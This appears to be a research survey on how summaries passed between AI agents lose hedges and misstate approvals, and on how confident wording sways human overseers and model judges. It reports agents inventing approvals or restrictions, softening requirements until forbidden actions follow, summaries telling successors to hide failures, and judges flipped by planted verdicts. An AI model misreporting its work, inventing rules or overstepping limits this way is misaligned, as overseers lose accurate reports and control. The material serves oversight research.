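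Small changes add up across successive summaries. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, give the example of a legal opinion that starts as "probably acceptable if X and Y", becomes "Legal is comfortable" and ends as "Legal approved". Someone who compared each version with the one before might accept every change. An overseer who sees only the last version doesn't know there were any conditions.

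### A formula for surviving hedges

Suppose every summary keeps a given hedge with probability $r$. The chance that the hedge survives $n$ summaries in a row is then:

$$P(\text{survives } n \text{ summaries}) = r^n$$

With $r = 0.625$, of 64 hedges in a source, 40 would reach the first summary, 25 (39%) the second and about 16 (24%) the third. This value of $r$ is only an illustration, and it is optimistic compared with the clinical benchmark, where models without special instructions kept the original level of certainty in less than half of the claims they retained.

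The formula assumes that $r$ is the same at every step, that a lost hedge never comes back, and that the steps are independent, so a hedge that has survived two summaries is no more likely to survive the third than it was to survive the first. Independence matters a great deal. Suppose half of the hedges survive each summary 95% of the time, perhaps because they belong to the main finding, while the other half survive 30% of the time. The average for the first summary is still 62.5%, but 44% of the hedges now survive three summaries, because most of those that remain after the first are the kind with the 95% survival rate. Measuring one step is therefore not enough to predict how many hedges survive the whole chain.

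### An approval that nobody gave

Ma and colleagues built simulated office workflows to find out where such changes happen. In one, a customer wants an 18% discount for renewing a contract. A finance manager says in a meeting that they personally lean towards it, based on the numbers. Only a pricing committee can approve the discount, and nobody has asked the committee.

One agent summarizes the meeting from a transcript that no other agent sees. Others use that summary to update the customer database, revise the sales forecast and draft an email to the customer, and a sales agent decides whether to send the email. A sixth agent handles any requests for approval. Ten models each ran the workflow 15 times, and GPT-5.6 Sol judged every document. The table shows the percentage of documents that misstated each kind of information in the first pass through the workflow.

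| Document | Manager's hedge | Whether anyone had decided | Scope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting summary | 93.8 | 2.1 | 0.0 |
| Customer database | 54.9 | 28.7 | 3.3 |
| Sales forecast | 54.5 | 25.3 | 1.3 |
| Email draft | 37.0 | 22.0 | 2.0 |
| Email sent | 36.0 | 25.0 | 3.0 |

The first summary dropped the manager's hedge in 137 of the 146 cases the judge could assess (93.8%), while the scope stayed nearly intact throughout. A reader who checked only the facts of the deal would have found almost nothing wrong. All the runs used the same remark in this one scenario, so that rate is a poor estimate for hedges in general.

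Few of the first summaries went as far as misstating whether anyone had decided. That error most often began in the customer database, where it first appeared in 41 runs. None of the four values in the database's status field meant that one manager liked the idea and the committee hadn't seen it, and the notes field was limited to 200 characters. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem, in which an agent that is still unsure has to commit to a single answer, action or field value because the next step needs one, and the next agent treats it as settled.

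In 50 runs, an agent had to combine the database and the meeting summary when they contradicted each other. The agent chose the more definite version 41 times and the less definite one nine times, and it never pointed out the contradiction.

These results don't fit the formula. If every step had kept the hedge as rarely as the first one did (about 6% of the time), fewer than 1% of the database entries would have represented it correctly, but the judge accepted 45% of them. The later agents never saw the transcript, so they can't have recovered the manager's words, but they may have added caution of their own. In one run that Ma and colleagues trace step by step, the first summary dropped the hedge, but two later documents mentioned that the discount needed approval. The final email presented the discount as approved.

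### What stopped false approvals

A false status appeared at some handoff in 96 of the 150 runs, and later steps caught it before it reached the customer in 60 of them. The sales agent's decision whether to send the email accounted for 35 of these catches. Agents sent 100 emails in total, and 38 misstated whether anyone had approved the discount or submitted it for approval. (That is two more than the 36 uncaught cases, so a couple of errors probably first appeared in the email itself.)

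The researchers also varied the workflow, with 30 runs for each version:

| Version | Emails sent | False status | Accurate status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with the sales quarter ending in 18 days | 21 | 9 | 12 |
| No time pressure, with 120 days left | 13 | 5 | 8 |
| Use the less committal version when documents disagree | 21 | 5 | 16 |
| Four more fields in the database | 25 | 12 | 13 |
| Agents must ask the approver about the discount | 20 | 7 | 13 |

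Removing the time pressure and changing the merge rule each cut the number of false emails from nine to five. Without time pressure, however, the agents also sent fewer accurate emails, so the share of emails that were false fell only from 43% to 38%. Changing the merge rule reduced that share to 24% without reducing the total number of emails. With only 30 runs each, either difference could be due to chance, but the merge rule change is the better candidate for further testing.

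Adding database fields for approval details gave the worst result. Ma and colleagues suspect that agents took filled-in approval fields as a sign that someone had done the review. When agents had to ask the approver a question, they got an answer in 29 of 30 runs, but seven customers still received a false email, partly because agents didn't always reconcile the answer with documents they had already written.

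### Requirements that turn into suggestions

A handoff can also make a firm finding seem less certain. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, studied tasks in which a reviewing agent had correctly found that an action must wait. For example, nobody may send a summary to an outside vendor until the security team approves it. A model then wrote a handoff for another agent, which acted on it without access to the full policy. In one case the model described the missing approval as "a formality" that should not hold up the deadline. The next agent acknowledged that the approval was missing and asked to send the summary anyway.

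No agent chose a forbidden action when the handoff kept the requirement unchanged. After several rounds of compression, 97.2% of handoffs had weakened or lost the requirement, and 31.9% of the runs ended in a forbidden action. Handoffs that left an unresolved approval for the next agent to sort out weakened the requirement less often (76.7% of cases) but led to forbidden actions more often (60.8%), so the number of damaged handoffs is a poor guide to how much harm they cause.

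Sun and colleagues designed these conditions to put pressure on the requirement, with deadlines, existing plans or repeated assurances of low risk. They also had a model simulate the rounds of compression within a single response. The rates show how often handoffs can fail under such pressure, and ordinary handoffs may fail less often. In a separate comparison, light summarizing weakened a quarter of the requirements and led to no forbidden actions.

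Here a firm rule became tentative, whereas the opinion in the discount scenario went from tentative to firm. Both changes made it easier to finish the task, since the email to the customer and the summary for the vendor could then be sent. An overseer who looks only for exaggerated certainty would miss the weakened rule, so it helps to ask what a change of wording would allow someone to do.

### Rules and approvals that agents invent

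The survival formula counts only what summaries lose, but summaries can also add content. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, looked for invented rules in the notes that agents write for themselves at compaction. Each synthetic task had a list of what the agent was allowed to do, so Chu could check every statement about permissions against it.

On new tasks, two AI readers confirmed an unsupported restriction in 1.2% of the notes by one small model and 2.4% of those by another. For unsupported approvals, the rates were 0.1% and 1.3%. The true rates are probably higher, because the AI readers saw only notes that a simple program had flagged, and the two people who checked a sample of these confirmed problems more often than the AI readers did.

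Many of the invented restrictions seem to have started as guesses. In 46 of 64 cases from the development tasks, the agent had earlier connected the action with approval in its reasoning, often tentatively, as in "Before publishing, I might need approval". The note then listed the approval as a requirement, and the next agent had no way to know that a hedge had been dropped.

Invented approvals were rarer but more dangerous. In one task, a person named Ben Mehta approved renaming a folder and then withdrew the approval. The agent's note mentioned the approval but not the withdrawal, and its successor renamed the folder in two of four runs. When Chu replaced the false sentence with neutral filler, the successor did not rename the folder in any run. Across two sets of such cases, the same edit cut unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 of 120 runs, though Chu decided to combine the sets after seeing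 the results. In a later set the drop was smaller, from 17 to 11 of 48. The evidence that invented restrictions change behavior is weaker. Chu's preplanned test found no significant effect, and a follow-up found a significant effect that depended heavily on a few tasks.

A change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the agent receives, prevented most of the invented restrictions. Chu replaced the vague sentence "Some actions need approval" with an explanation that only the rules or the user's request could make approval necessary. The share of notes with an unsupported restriction fell from 5.0% to 1.8% on the development tasks and from 1.8% to 0.3% on new ones, while agents asked for required approvals about as often as before. The change works only if the rules or the request list every approval that is needed.

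Chu tested small models, but larger companies have seen similar behavior. According to Chu, OpenAI found that 2.15% of one model's compactions during training, and 0.27% of another's, produced summaries that included instructions to hide failures or invent missing data.

### Summarizing the record or the previous summary

A long chain of summaries could degrade evidence because each note is short, or because each writer sees only the note before it. Liu (2026) separated these two causes in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*. Agents played 56 small text games with hidden rules, scored from 0 to 5. Eight agents in a chain each played one round and passed a note of at most 300 characters to the next. Each game's full rules could fit in a note, since the designers had stated them within the same limit.

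Liu compared this chain with three alternatives. These are the average scores in rounds five to eight for GPT-6.1 Sol, on the ten games where the ordinary chain lost the most:

| What each player had | What the note's writer saw | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A 300-character note | The previous note and one round | 1.65 |
| A 300-character note | The full record of all rounds | 3.47 |
| The full record | No note | 4.29 |
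| Its own memory of all rounds | No note | 4.24 |

Replacing the player did not lower the score as long as the new player received the full record. Compressing the record once lowered it by about 0.8 points, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by a further 1.8. Repeated compression also caused most of the loss for GPT-6 Astra, but only 40% of it for the weaker GPT-5.6 Terra.

Liu chose these ten games because the ordinary chain did worst on them, which probably exaggerates the benefit of going back to the record. Across all 56 games, the ordinary chain scored 3.77, the chain whose writers saw the record scored 4.16, and a single agent with its own memory scored 4.41. Access to the record recovered about 60% of the loss, which is still a large effect given that the notes did not get longer. Asking the writers to revise the old note, or to list what was confirmed, ruled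 out and still open, made little difference. Longer notes helped, perhaps because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions.

Liu also tracked whether each rule appeared correctly from one note to the next. GPT-6.1 Sol kept a correctly stated rule 89% of the time and supplied a missing one 14% of the time. This suggests a better version of the survival formula, with a probability $k$ of keeping an item and a probability $g$ of gaining one that is missing. If $p_n$ is the share of rules that note $n$ states correctly, then:

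$$p_{n+1} = k\,p_n + g\,(1 - p_n)$$

In the first notes, agents stated 30% of the rules correctly. With $k = 0.89$ and $g = 0.14$, the formula predicts 48% by the fifth note, and the actual figure was 50%. The notes improved because every agent played a new round and could learn something its predecessor had missed. An agent that only summarizes a summary has no new evidence, so $g$ is close to zero and the losses accumulate as in the simple formula.

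Hedges are probably lost for the same reason as the rules of the game, although the two are different and Liu did not measure how certain the notes sounded. A writer who doesn't yet understand an observation is likely to leave it out, and a later writer who could have made sense of it never sees it. An odd log entry may seem unimportant now, but the next investigator may need it to judge how far to trust the main finding.

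### When later agents can read the evidence themselves

In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) gave every agent in a chain the same official evidence. The agents judged whether 32 Taiwanese politicians should lose their posts in recall votes, on a scale from −1 (strongly against recall) to +1 (strongly for). The first agent also saw ten social media comments, most of them in favor of recall. Each later agent received the previous agent's position, its confidence as a number, and its reason in words.

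The comments moved the first agent by 0.171 towards recall. The shift fell to 0.105 at the second agent and 0.078 at the third, nearly half its original size. Agents that received a position different from the one they would have reached on the evidence alone changed it 42% of the time, and on average they moved about a quarter of the way back to their own reading. Hsu and colleagues call this re-anchoring.

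The size of the shift also depended on what the agents passed on. The average shift in the second and third agents was 0.097 when agents passed on everything, 0.067 when they passed on only the reason, and 0.021 when they passed on only the numbers. A field such as "confidence: 0.6" may therefore do little to make the next agent cautious, and explaining the doubt in words as well is safer. However, the experiment measured how a biased opinion spreads, and nobody has shown that doubts spread in the same way.

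Free text can also carry influence that a reader won't notice. Only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but the rest still came with a shift towards recall. An overseer reading the agents' messages would rarely have found the source of the bias. The study covers one political topic, three models from 2025, and chains of three agents, so it can't show whether longer chains would return fully to the evidence.

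### Two reports from one source

Chains often branch and join again, so several accounts of the same source can reach the overseer separately. Ma and colleagues call it false corroboration when someone counts such accounts as independent support. In their example, the procurement, product and finance departments each write a favorable review based on the same dashboard, and the approval lists the result as independently confirmed by three departments.

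They did not run this scenario, but their auditing agent found similar cases in logs from other systems. In one, a program assigned arbitrary scores that decided the answer in advance. A second agent returned the program's output, and the final summary presented the agreement between agents as free of assumptions.

Repeating a report can persuade model judges to accept a false claim. In an experiment from *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, the model phi4 accepted 33% of false claims about invented people when it saw one report and 96% when it saw three identical copies. Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance rate rose from 11% to 59%, and reached 100% when the three reports had different wording. This is a particular problem for chains of summaries because summarizers reword what they read, so three agents that summarize one article produce three texts that look like separate reports.

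Careful reading can't fix this if the reports don't identify their sources. Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives the condition under which a new report $Z$ adds nothing to the existing reports $R$ about an unknown quantity $\Theta$:

$$I(\Theta; Z \mid R) = 0$$

Someone who already has $R$ learns nothing more about $\Theta$ from $Z$. Bara shows that no method that uses only the text of the reports can reliably tell whether they are copies, since independent observers may write nearly identical reports and copies may look different. In tests with simulated documents, Bara increased the number of reports on one source from 1 to 32 and combined them as if they were independent. The stated range contained the true value for 94.0% of estimates with 1 report and 26.3% with 32.

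A second reading of the same source can correct a mistake in the first, but it can't add evidence that the source doesn't contain, and agents built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes. A final reviewer may not solve the problem either. In *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026), agents that shared a feed of information accepted more than half of the rumors even when a judge with access to the original material reviewed their conclusions.

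Telling a judge that reports are copies helps only some judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro took account of a note that all the copies came from one news agency story, but two locally run models did not. Grouping reports by source before a judge sees them is safer, so that three versions of one article appear as one item.

### What to pass along at each handoff

Access to the original record is the most useful thing to pass along. Whoever writes the next summary should work from that record, as Liu's results suggest, and use the previous summary as a guide to it. Storing the record outside the agent's working conversation takes disk space but does not use up the agent's limited reading capacity.

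A handoff note should keep the source's wording for any important claim, preferably as a quotation. It should also separate what the writer observed from what it inferred or heard from another agent. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) found that honest agents could keep repeating false evidence after the agent that introduced it had left. The paper recommends keeping firsthand evidence separate from repeated accounts.

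Handoffs need more detail when they pass on requirements. Sun and colleagues repaired damaged handoffs by adding four things: a clear label that the action must stop, the unmet condition, who can resolve it, and what the agent may do in the meantime. The rate of forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. When the researchers left out only the stop label, 7.0% of agents still chose a forbidden action, but leaving out any one of the other three led to no forbidden actions. Telling the next agent to check for authorization worked almost as well, with a rate of 1.6%, but the handoff was still wrong for anyone else who used it.

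For the discount, a complete note could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim and speaker | One finance manager personally leans towards an 18% discount. |
| Basis | The writer read this in the meeting transcript (link). |
| Shared source | The database entry and the forecast rely on the same transcript. |
| Decision | None. Nobody has submitted a request to the pricing committee. |
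| Stop | Do not offer or confirm the discount. |
| Who can lift the stop | The pricing committee. |
| Allowed meanwhile | Ask the committee, and tell the customer that there is no decision yet. |

Nobody has tested this combination, and the poor result with extra database fields suggests that a completed form can look like a completed review. The decision entry should therefore link to the committee's own record, and an agent should change it only when that record changes. Ma and colleagues tried a simpler repair, a pre-send check that stopped the sales agent from describing unfinished approval steps as complete. In 20 new runs with one model, every email went out, but three still gave a false status. The researchers traced these errors to outdated or exaggerated summaries, including cases where an old summary had overwritten a real approval. They concluded that all the documents need to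 agree with a single, versioned record of the decision.

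## How readers and model judges respond to confident wording

A missing hedge does harm only if it changes what someone decides. The earlier log-warning example assumed that an overseer would read the unhedged word "fault" as strong evidence and shut down a healthy service. Experiments show that people rely less on hedged answers, though greater confidence does not always make an answer more convincing. Confident wording also sways model judges, including those with tools to check the facts.

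### How a hedge changes what people do with an answer

Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI search engine. When the engine began its answers with first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, apparently because they accepted fewer of its wrong answers, though they still accepted some. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had a weaker effect that could have been chance. This matters for summaries because the hedges in digests and monitoring reports are nearly always impersonal.

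A hedge can also prompt people to check a claim. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which people who saw cues like "I'm not sure" were more likely to verify the information than to rely on the AI. This may be a hedge's most useful effect for an overseer who has access to the source.

Wu and colleagues asked 304 people in the US to judge factual claims and opinions before and after reading an AI's response. Participants answered on a slider from 0% to 100% that could not rest at 50%, so everyone had to take a side. The responses had either a lot of detail (citations, facts and statistics) or little, and their tone conveyed low, medium or high confidence. The researchers recorded whether people changed sides and how far their belief moved.

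Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Highly confident responses also shifted beliefs, but fewer people changed sides. A mild hedge is therefore not a reliable sign that the writer was careful. Reports that cite sources and admit a little doubt may be the most persuasive, whether or not they are right.

### What the model knows and what the reader infers

A reader has to guess how sure a model is from the text alone. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) compared people's confidence in a model's answers with the model's confidence, measured from its internal probabilities. They call the difference the calibration gap. If a model gives its answer a 60% chance of being right and a reader puts it at 80%, the gap is 20 points. They also measured a discrimination gap, or how much worse people are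 than the model at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

People who read the models' usual explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. Both gaps narrowed when the researchers adjusted the explanations to match each model's internal confidence.

This is good evidence that wording can give readers information they would otherwise lack. But the repair worked because the researchers had a number to match the wording to. A summarizer would need to match its wording to the certainty of the source, which models often fail to do. The effect of length also suggests that an overseer may wrongly assume a long report reflects thorough work.

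### Do models persuade because they sound sure?

Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, compared how well a model and humans persuade people. In the main study, 888 people took a ten-question quiz with two possible answers per question. Some worked alone, and the rest chatted with a persuader, either another person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the persuader was told to argue for either the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned more for correct answers, and human persuaders earned more when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. The table shows how often quiz takers chose the persuader's answer.

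| Persuader argued for | Claude (%) | Human (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 88.6 | 85.1 |
| The wrong answer | 45.7 | 35.4 |
| Both kinds together | 67.5 | 59.9 |

Claude's advantage was about three times as large when it argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers had been warned that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", but the warning did not fully protect them.

One possible reason is that the models sounded surer. Human persuaders hedged about 40% more than the models did, and Liu and colleagues suggest that the models persuaded people by expressing more conviction. Their evidence includes a mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether confident language could account for the effect of having a model as the persuader. This can't establish the cause, because the study didn't assign the level of confidence at random. The models also wrote in a more sophisticated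 style, and that or something else about their messages might have persuaded people instead. Wu and colleagues varied the tone directly in their experiment, and the most confident tone was not the best at changing people's minds.

Claude became less persuasive during the quiz, but the human persuaders did not. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to people finding out that the AI was unreliable. Overseers often lack this feedback, particularly after they wrongly judge something safe. Both models in the research date from 2024, so the exact figures are a poor guide to current ones.

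### Readers who have seen the source

Aiello (2026) tested a situation close to that of an overseer reading a model-written summary. About 900 people answered questions about videos with or without an AI assistant. Among those who had not watched the video, accuracy fell to about 20% when the assistant was deceptive, yet their confidence held up, so it gave them no warning that something was wrong.

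Readers who see the source first can compare the summary with it, but memory is easy to alter. Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, had 432 people read an accurate account of a domestic-violence incident and, 24 hours later, an AI-generated police report about it. The same team reports in *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026) that errors in such reports can distort people's memory and view of an incident. Two safeguards, including having people actively review the report, gave partial protection.

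PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation* offers weaker evidence. It describes an experiment in which people read an article and then either read a summary of it or discussed it with a chatbot. Those who read a misleading summary had slightly more false memories than those who read an honest summary or only the article, but the difference could have been due to chance. A misleading chatbot caused the most false memories. A written summary may therefore be less dangerous than a conversation with the model that wrote it. This matters because asking the agent follow-up questions is a natural way to resolve a doubt.

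It is safer for an overseer who read the logs yesterday to write down the main findings and their limits before opening today's summary than to check the summary from memory. The overseer can then go back to the logs wherever the notes and the summary disagree.

General warnings about AI-generated text work less well than correcting specific false claims. *Countering AI-Generated Misinformation With Pre-Emptive Source Discreditation and Debunking* reports two experiments with 1,223 participants in total. A misleading article influenced people's reasoning whether its label named a human or an AI as the author. A disclaimer that AI-generated information may be misleading had no effect. A stronger warning lowered people's general trust in AI but did not significantly reduce the article's influence. Correcting the article's specific false claims did help.

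Overseers also cannot easily report how much a summary has influenced them. In *First Impressions* (2026), an experiment on product reviews, readers shifted their ratings towards an AI summary, often even when they called it unhelpful. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), about one in five of the 2,004 participants answered incorrectly when asked whether their search page had contained an AI summary. A better way to find out whether a summary changes decisions is to give some overseers the summary and others the source, and compare what they decide.

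### What "likely" means to different readers

Even when a summary keeps a hedge, readers may not understand it as the writer did. In 1951, a US intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". The analyst Sherman Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the officials who had agreed on this phrase had odds in mind ranging from about 20% to about 80%.

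People also disagree about how confident model-written hedges sound. Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, had online workers rate the confidence of 10,000 hedged sentences from 0 to 100, with five ratings for each sentence. They kept only the ratings that fell within one standard deviation of the average given by a group of reliable workers for the same level of confidence. About 26% of the ratings (12,762 of 50,000) passed, compared with the 68% or so that would have passed if everyone's ratings had followed the same bell curve as the reliable group's. Only 1,622 sentences kept at least three ratings.

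The 26% reflects carelessness as well as honest disagreement, since some workers gave a score of 100 to sentences that declined to answer the question. But even attentive readers may read a monitoring report quickly, so a summary should not depend on all of them interpreting "probably" the same way.

Some professions deal with this by giving each phrase a fixed meaning. The table compares the scales used by US intelligence agencies and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research.

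| Phrase | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain / virtually certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

A 60% chance is "likely" on the first scale but only "about as likely as not" on the second. Someone who reads "likely" in a summary needs to know which scale, if any, the writer used.

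Both systems also separate the probability of an event from confidence in the judgment. A forecaster may put the chance of rain at 50% from excellent data or from a guess, and the two deserve different treatment. GRADE, a system for rating medical evidence, deals mainly with confidence. It rates the certainty of the evidence for an effect as high, moderate, low or very low, and recommends wording for each level. A treatment "reduces" pain if the certainty is high, "probably reduces" it if moderate, and "may reduce" it if low. If the certainty is very low, the text should state that the evidence is very uncertain. A model that shortens "may reduce" to "reduces" when summarizing a review that uses this wording overstates the certainty of the evidence by two levels.

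Tests of the probability scales show that defining a word helps little unless the definition is next to it. *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World* (Budescu and colleagues, 2014) reports that people in 24 countries took the IPCC's probability phrases to mean something closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their readings were closer to the official meaning when the sentence included the numerical range.

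*Verbal Probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the intelligence scale with 924 people. When the range appeared in brackets after the phrase, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", an average of 66% of interpretations matched the standard, compared with 32% without guidance. Putting the same numbers in a pop-up or behind a link to the full table did not help much, and a glossary at the end of a report would probably do no better.

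Even in the best format, a third of interpretations missed the official range. A fixed scale also doesn't help when the writer picks the wrong phrase, as models often did when they described simulated forecasts. When the source gives only a word, adding a range would invent precision, so the summary should keep the word.

### Model judges and assertive wording

Developers often have a model judge read a report before any person does, or instead of one. Ideally its verdict would depend on the evidence and not on how confidently someone presents it. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, express this as a condition on the judge's ranking $r$, given the texts $X$ and any cues $C$ that carry no evidence:

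$$\Pr(r \mid X, C) = \Pr(r \mid X)$$

In a test with 1,000 summaries, researchers changed the labels naming each summary's author and added cues of confidence and verbosity. The confidence and verbosity cues shifted the judges' choices even when the summaries were identical. They also changed the reasons the judges gave, so someone reading those reasons could think the preferred summary was really better.

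In *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, Lee and colleagues (2025) added phrases of certainty or doubt to answers and found that model judges marked down the ones that expressed doubt, whether or not they were correct. Tapwal and colleagues report that human evaluators did not do this. A developer who uses such a judge to choose between two summaries may end up with the one that omits its hedges. If the developer also trains the summarizer on the judge's scores, the summarizer could learn to omit hedges.

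### Planted verdicts

A judge that can run the code or query the database might resist confident claims better. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four judges with such tools on five sets of agent tasks. Each judge had the agent's full trajectory and had to investigate before deciding whether the agent had succeeded. Automatic checks supplied the right answer.

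The researchers ran each judge three times on a case and took the majority verdict. They then repeated the process with one added sentence stating that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. Because the sentence always contradicted the judge's verdict, it carried no information about who was right. Adding it overturned some of every judge's correct verdicts on every set of tasks, up to 40% depending on the judge and the set.

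In one case, a judge confirmed that an agent had moved all 200 rows of data to a new database, but still deferred to the "expert" note and failed the agent. The two Claude judges usually erred this way. In 67% of the overturned verdicts from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% of those from Claude Opus 4.7, the judge investigated about as well as before and reached the right conclusion, then reversed it to agree with the note. The two open-weight judges more often stopped investigating too soon or invented a reason to agree.

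Brown and colleagues varied the wording to find out what gave the note its force. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed attempts with a list of possible errors, and counted how many more errors it marked as present after reading different notes. Three things mattered:

- A note that stated a problem as fact had much more effect than one that asked the judge to check for the problem.
- "Definitely" had the most effect, followed by "likely", "appears" and "might".
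- A claim from a domain expert had the most effect and a claim from an earlier model judge the least, though every source that made a claim had a substantial effect.

A note that named a source but made no claim had about the same effect as irrelevant text of equal length. This is strong evidence that wording affects the judge, because everything else stayed the same, but this part of the test covered only one model. The easiest way for an overseer to apply this is to write "Check whether the migration lost any rows" in a judge's instructions instead of "The migration lost some rows."

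Hedges reduced the effect but did not remove it. One note still overturned about one in ten correct verdicts, even though its writer admitted to having barely looked at the work and suggested only that the agent "might not have completed the task."

On four of the five sets of tasks, false claims of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false claims of success did. The exception was SWE-Bench-Verified, where agents fix bugs in real software. There, the judges were more easily persuaded to approve bad work than to reject good work, perhaps because the records often contained passing tests. This exception matters because agents usually end their reports on coding tasks by claiming success and attaching passing tests.

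### Protecting a judge from confident claims

Brown and colleagues tried four defenses with Claude Sonnet 4.6. With no defense, the note overturned 18% of correct verdicts and corrected 30% of wrong ones. About a third of such corrections came from better investigation. The table shows the rates with each defense.

| Defense | Correct verdicts overturned (%) | Wrong verdicts corrected (%) |
|---|---|---|
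| None | 18 | 30 |
| One-line instruction not to defer to earlier reviews | 5 | 12 |
| Checklist that requires evidence for every requirement | 16 | 19 |
| Advice drawn from the judge's past runs | 8 | 13 |
| Second pass that looks for unsupported failures | 16 | 29 |

Whether the one-line instruction is worthwhile depends on how good the judge is without the note. If it is right in a share $a$ of cases, the instruction saves 13 points of the correct verdicts and gives up 18 points of the corrections, so it helps overall when

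$$0.13\,a > 0.18\,(1 - a), \qquad \text{or } a > 58\%.$$

For a judge that is right 80% of the time, a contradicting note would lower accuracy to about 72% without the instruction and 78% with it. These figures come from notes unrelated to the truth, and deferring would be more useful if the notes came from a real reviewer who is usually right. The researchers also wrote the instruction knowing what kind of note the judge would see, so it may work less well against claims they did not anticipate.

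The checklist did little, which makes sense if the judge already had the evidence and then overruled it. Tapwal and colleagues had more success with a stricter procedure. Their judge first wrote notes on each criterion, with passages from the source, and could not edit the notes afterwards. It then scored the summaries using only these notes, and the scores determined the ranking. This made the judges' decisions and explanations considerably more stable when the cues changed. The judges compared pairs of summaries, so it's unclear whether the method would work for a judge that has to investigate a long trajectory.

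A claim's effect also depends on its position. The planted note had roughly half as much effect in the middle of the trajectory as in the judge's standing instructions or the last message. A developer who wants a judge to see an agent's report can therefore keep it out of the instructions and leave it in the record, as one more thing for the judge to verify. Better still, the judge could reach a first verdict before seeing the report, which would also show how often the report changes the verdict.

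### When hedging hides sound evidence

Too much hedging can cause the opposite mistake. Suppose the warning in the log had been strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 20, but the summary mentioned only a "possible fault". An overseer who took that phrase to mean a ratio of 2 would put the chance of a fault at 18% instead of 69%, and would leave the service running even though it probably needs attention.

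People do give hedged claims less weight, and some move away from them. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, a surprisingly large number of responses moved people away from the AI's position, and this happened more often when the AI expressed low confidence. Many of these people had misread which side the AI was on, so heavy hedging may obscure a claim as well as weaken it. One response in the experiment hedged a fact that is easy to look up. Asked where the 2016 Summer Olympics took place, it answered "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro" and cited an encyclopedia.

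Hedging every finding also makes the hedges useless. The word "may" helps a reader tell weak findings from sound ones only if the summarizer uses it more often for the weak ones. If it appears in summaries of 90% of weak findings and 30% of sound ones, it is three times as likely to accompany a weak finding as a sound one. If the figures are 90% and 85%, the ratio is about 1.06, and the reader learns almost nothing from the word. A summarizer given a blanket instruction to be cautious could easily use "may" almost as often for sound findings as for weak ones.

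Wu and colleagues cite research by Xu and colleagues (2025) in which people performed better and were more satisfied when an AI expressed an appropriate amount of uncertainty than when it expressed too little or too much. A summary should hedge the claims that its source hedges, state the rest plainly, and give the reason for the doubt where there is room. For example, "The log has a warning that may indicate a fault, but the same warning appears in 20% of healthy services" takes one line and gives the overseer a number to reason with.

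## Judging a question from a debate between models

An overseer who reads a single confident report has to think of objections alone. In a debate, a second model raises them, because its task is to persuade the overseer that the first model is wrong.

The judge often can't read the source and depends on what the two sides choose to show, so debate can help only if each side fills in what the other leaves out. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), judges answered questions about stories they had not read, and the debaters showed them 3.5% of the text on average.

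### How debate and consultancy work

The stories were science fiction, about 28,000 characters long. Each question had one right and one wrong answer, and the researchers assigned one answer to each debater. A debate went like this:

1. The judge read the question and both answers and stated how likely each one was.
2. Each debater, who had the full story, wrote an opening argument without seeing the other's.
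3. The judge commented or asked questions and updated the probabilities.
4. The debaters replied in turn. Each reply could have up to 750 characters, including up to 250 of quotations that the software certified as genuine.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeated until the judge ended the debate and gave final probabilities.

The judge's score depended on the final probability $p$ of the right answer and the number of times $t$ that the judge had asked for another round:

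$$S = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

A judge who gave the right answer a 90% chance lost 0.15 points, while one who gave it 5% lost 4.3, so judges had good reason to admit doubt. A small penalty for each round discouraged them from continuing until they had seen most of the story.

Consultancy removes one of the debaters, and in these experiments the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. According to *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026), everyday use has the same structure, since a person usually questions one model about one answer. But in everyday use the model argues for the answer it favors, which is usually right more than half the time. Researchers call this version open consultancy.

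### Why an opponent should restore a missing caveat

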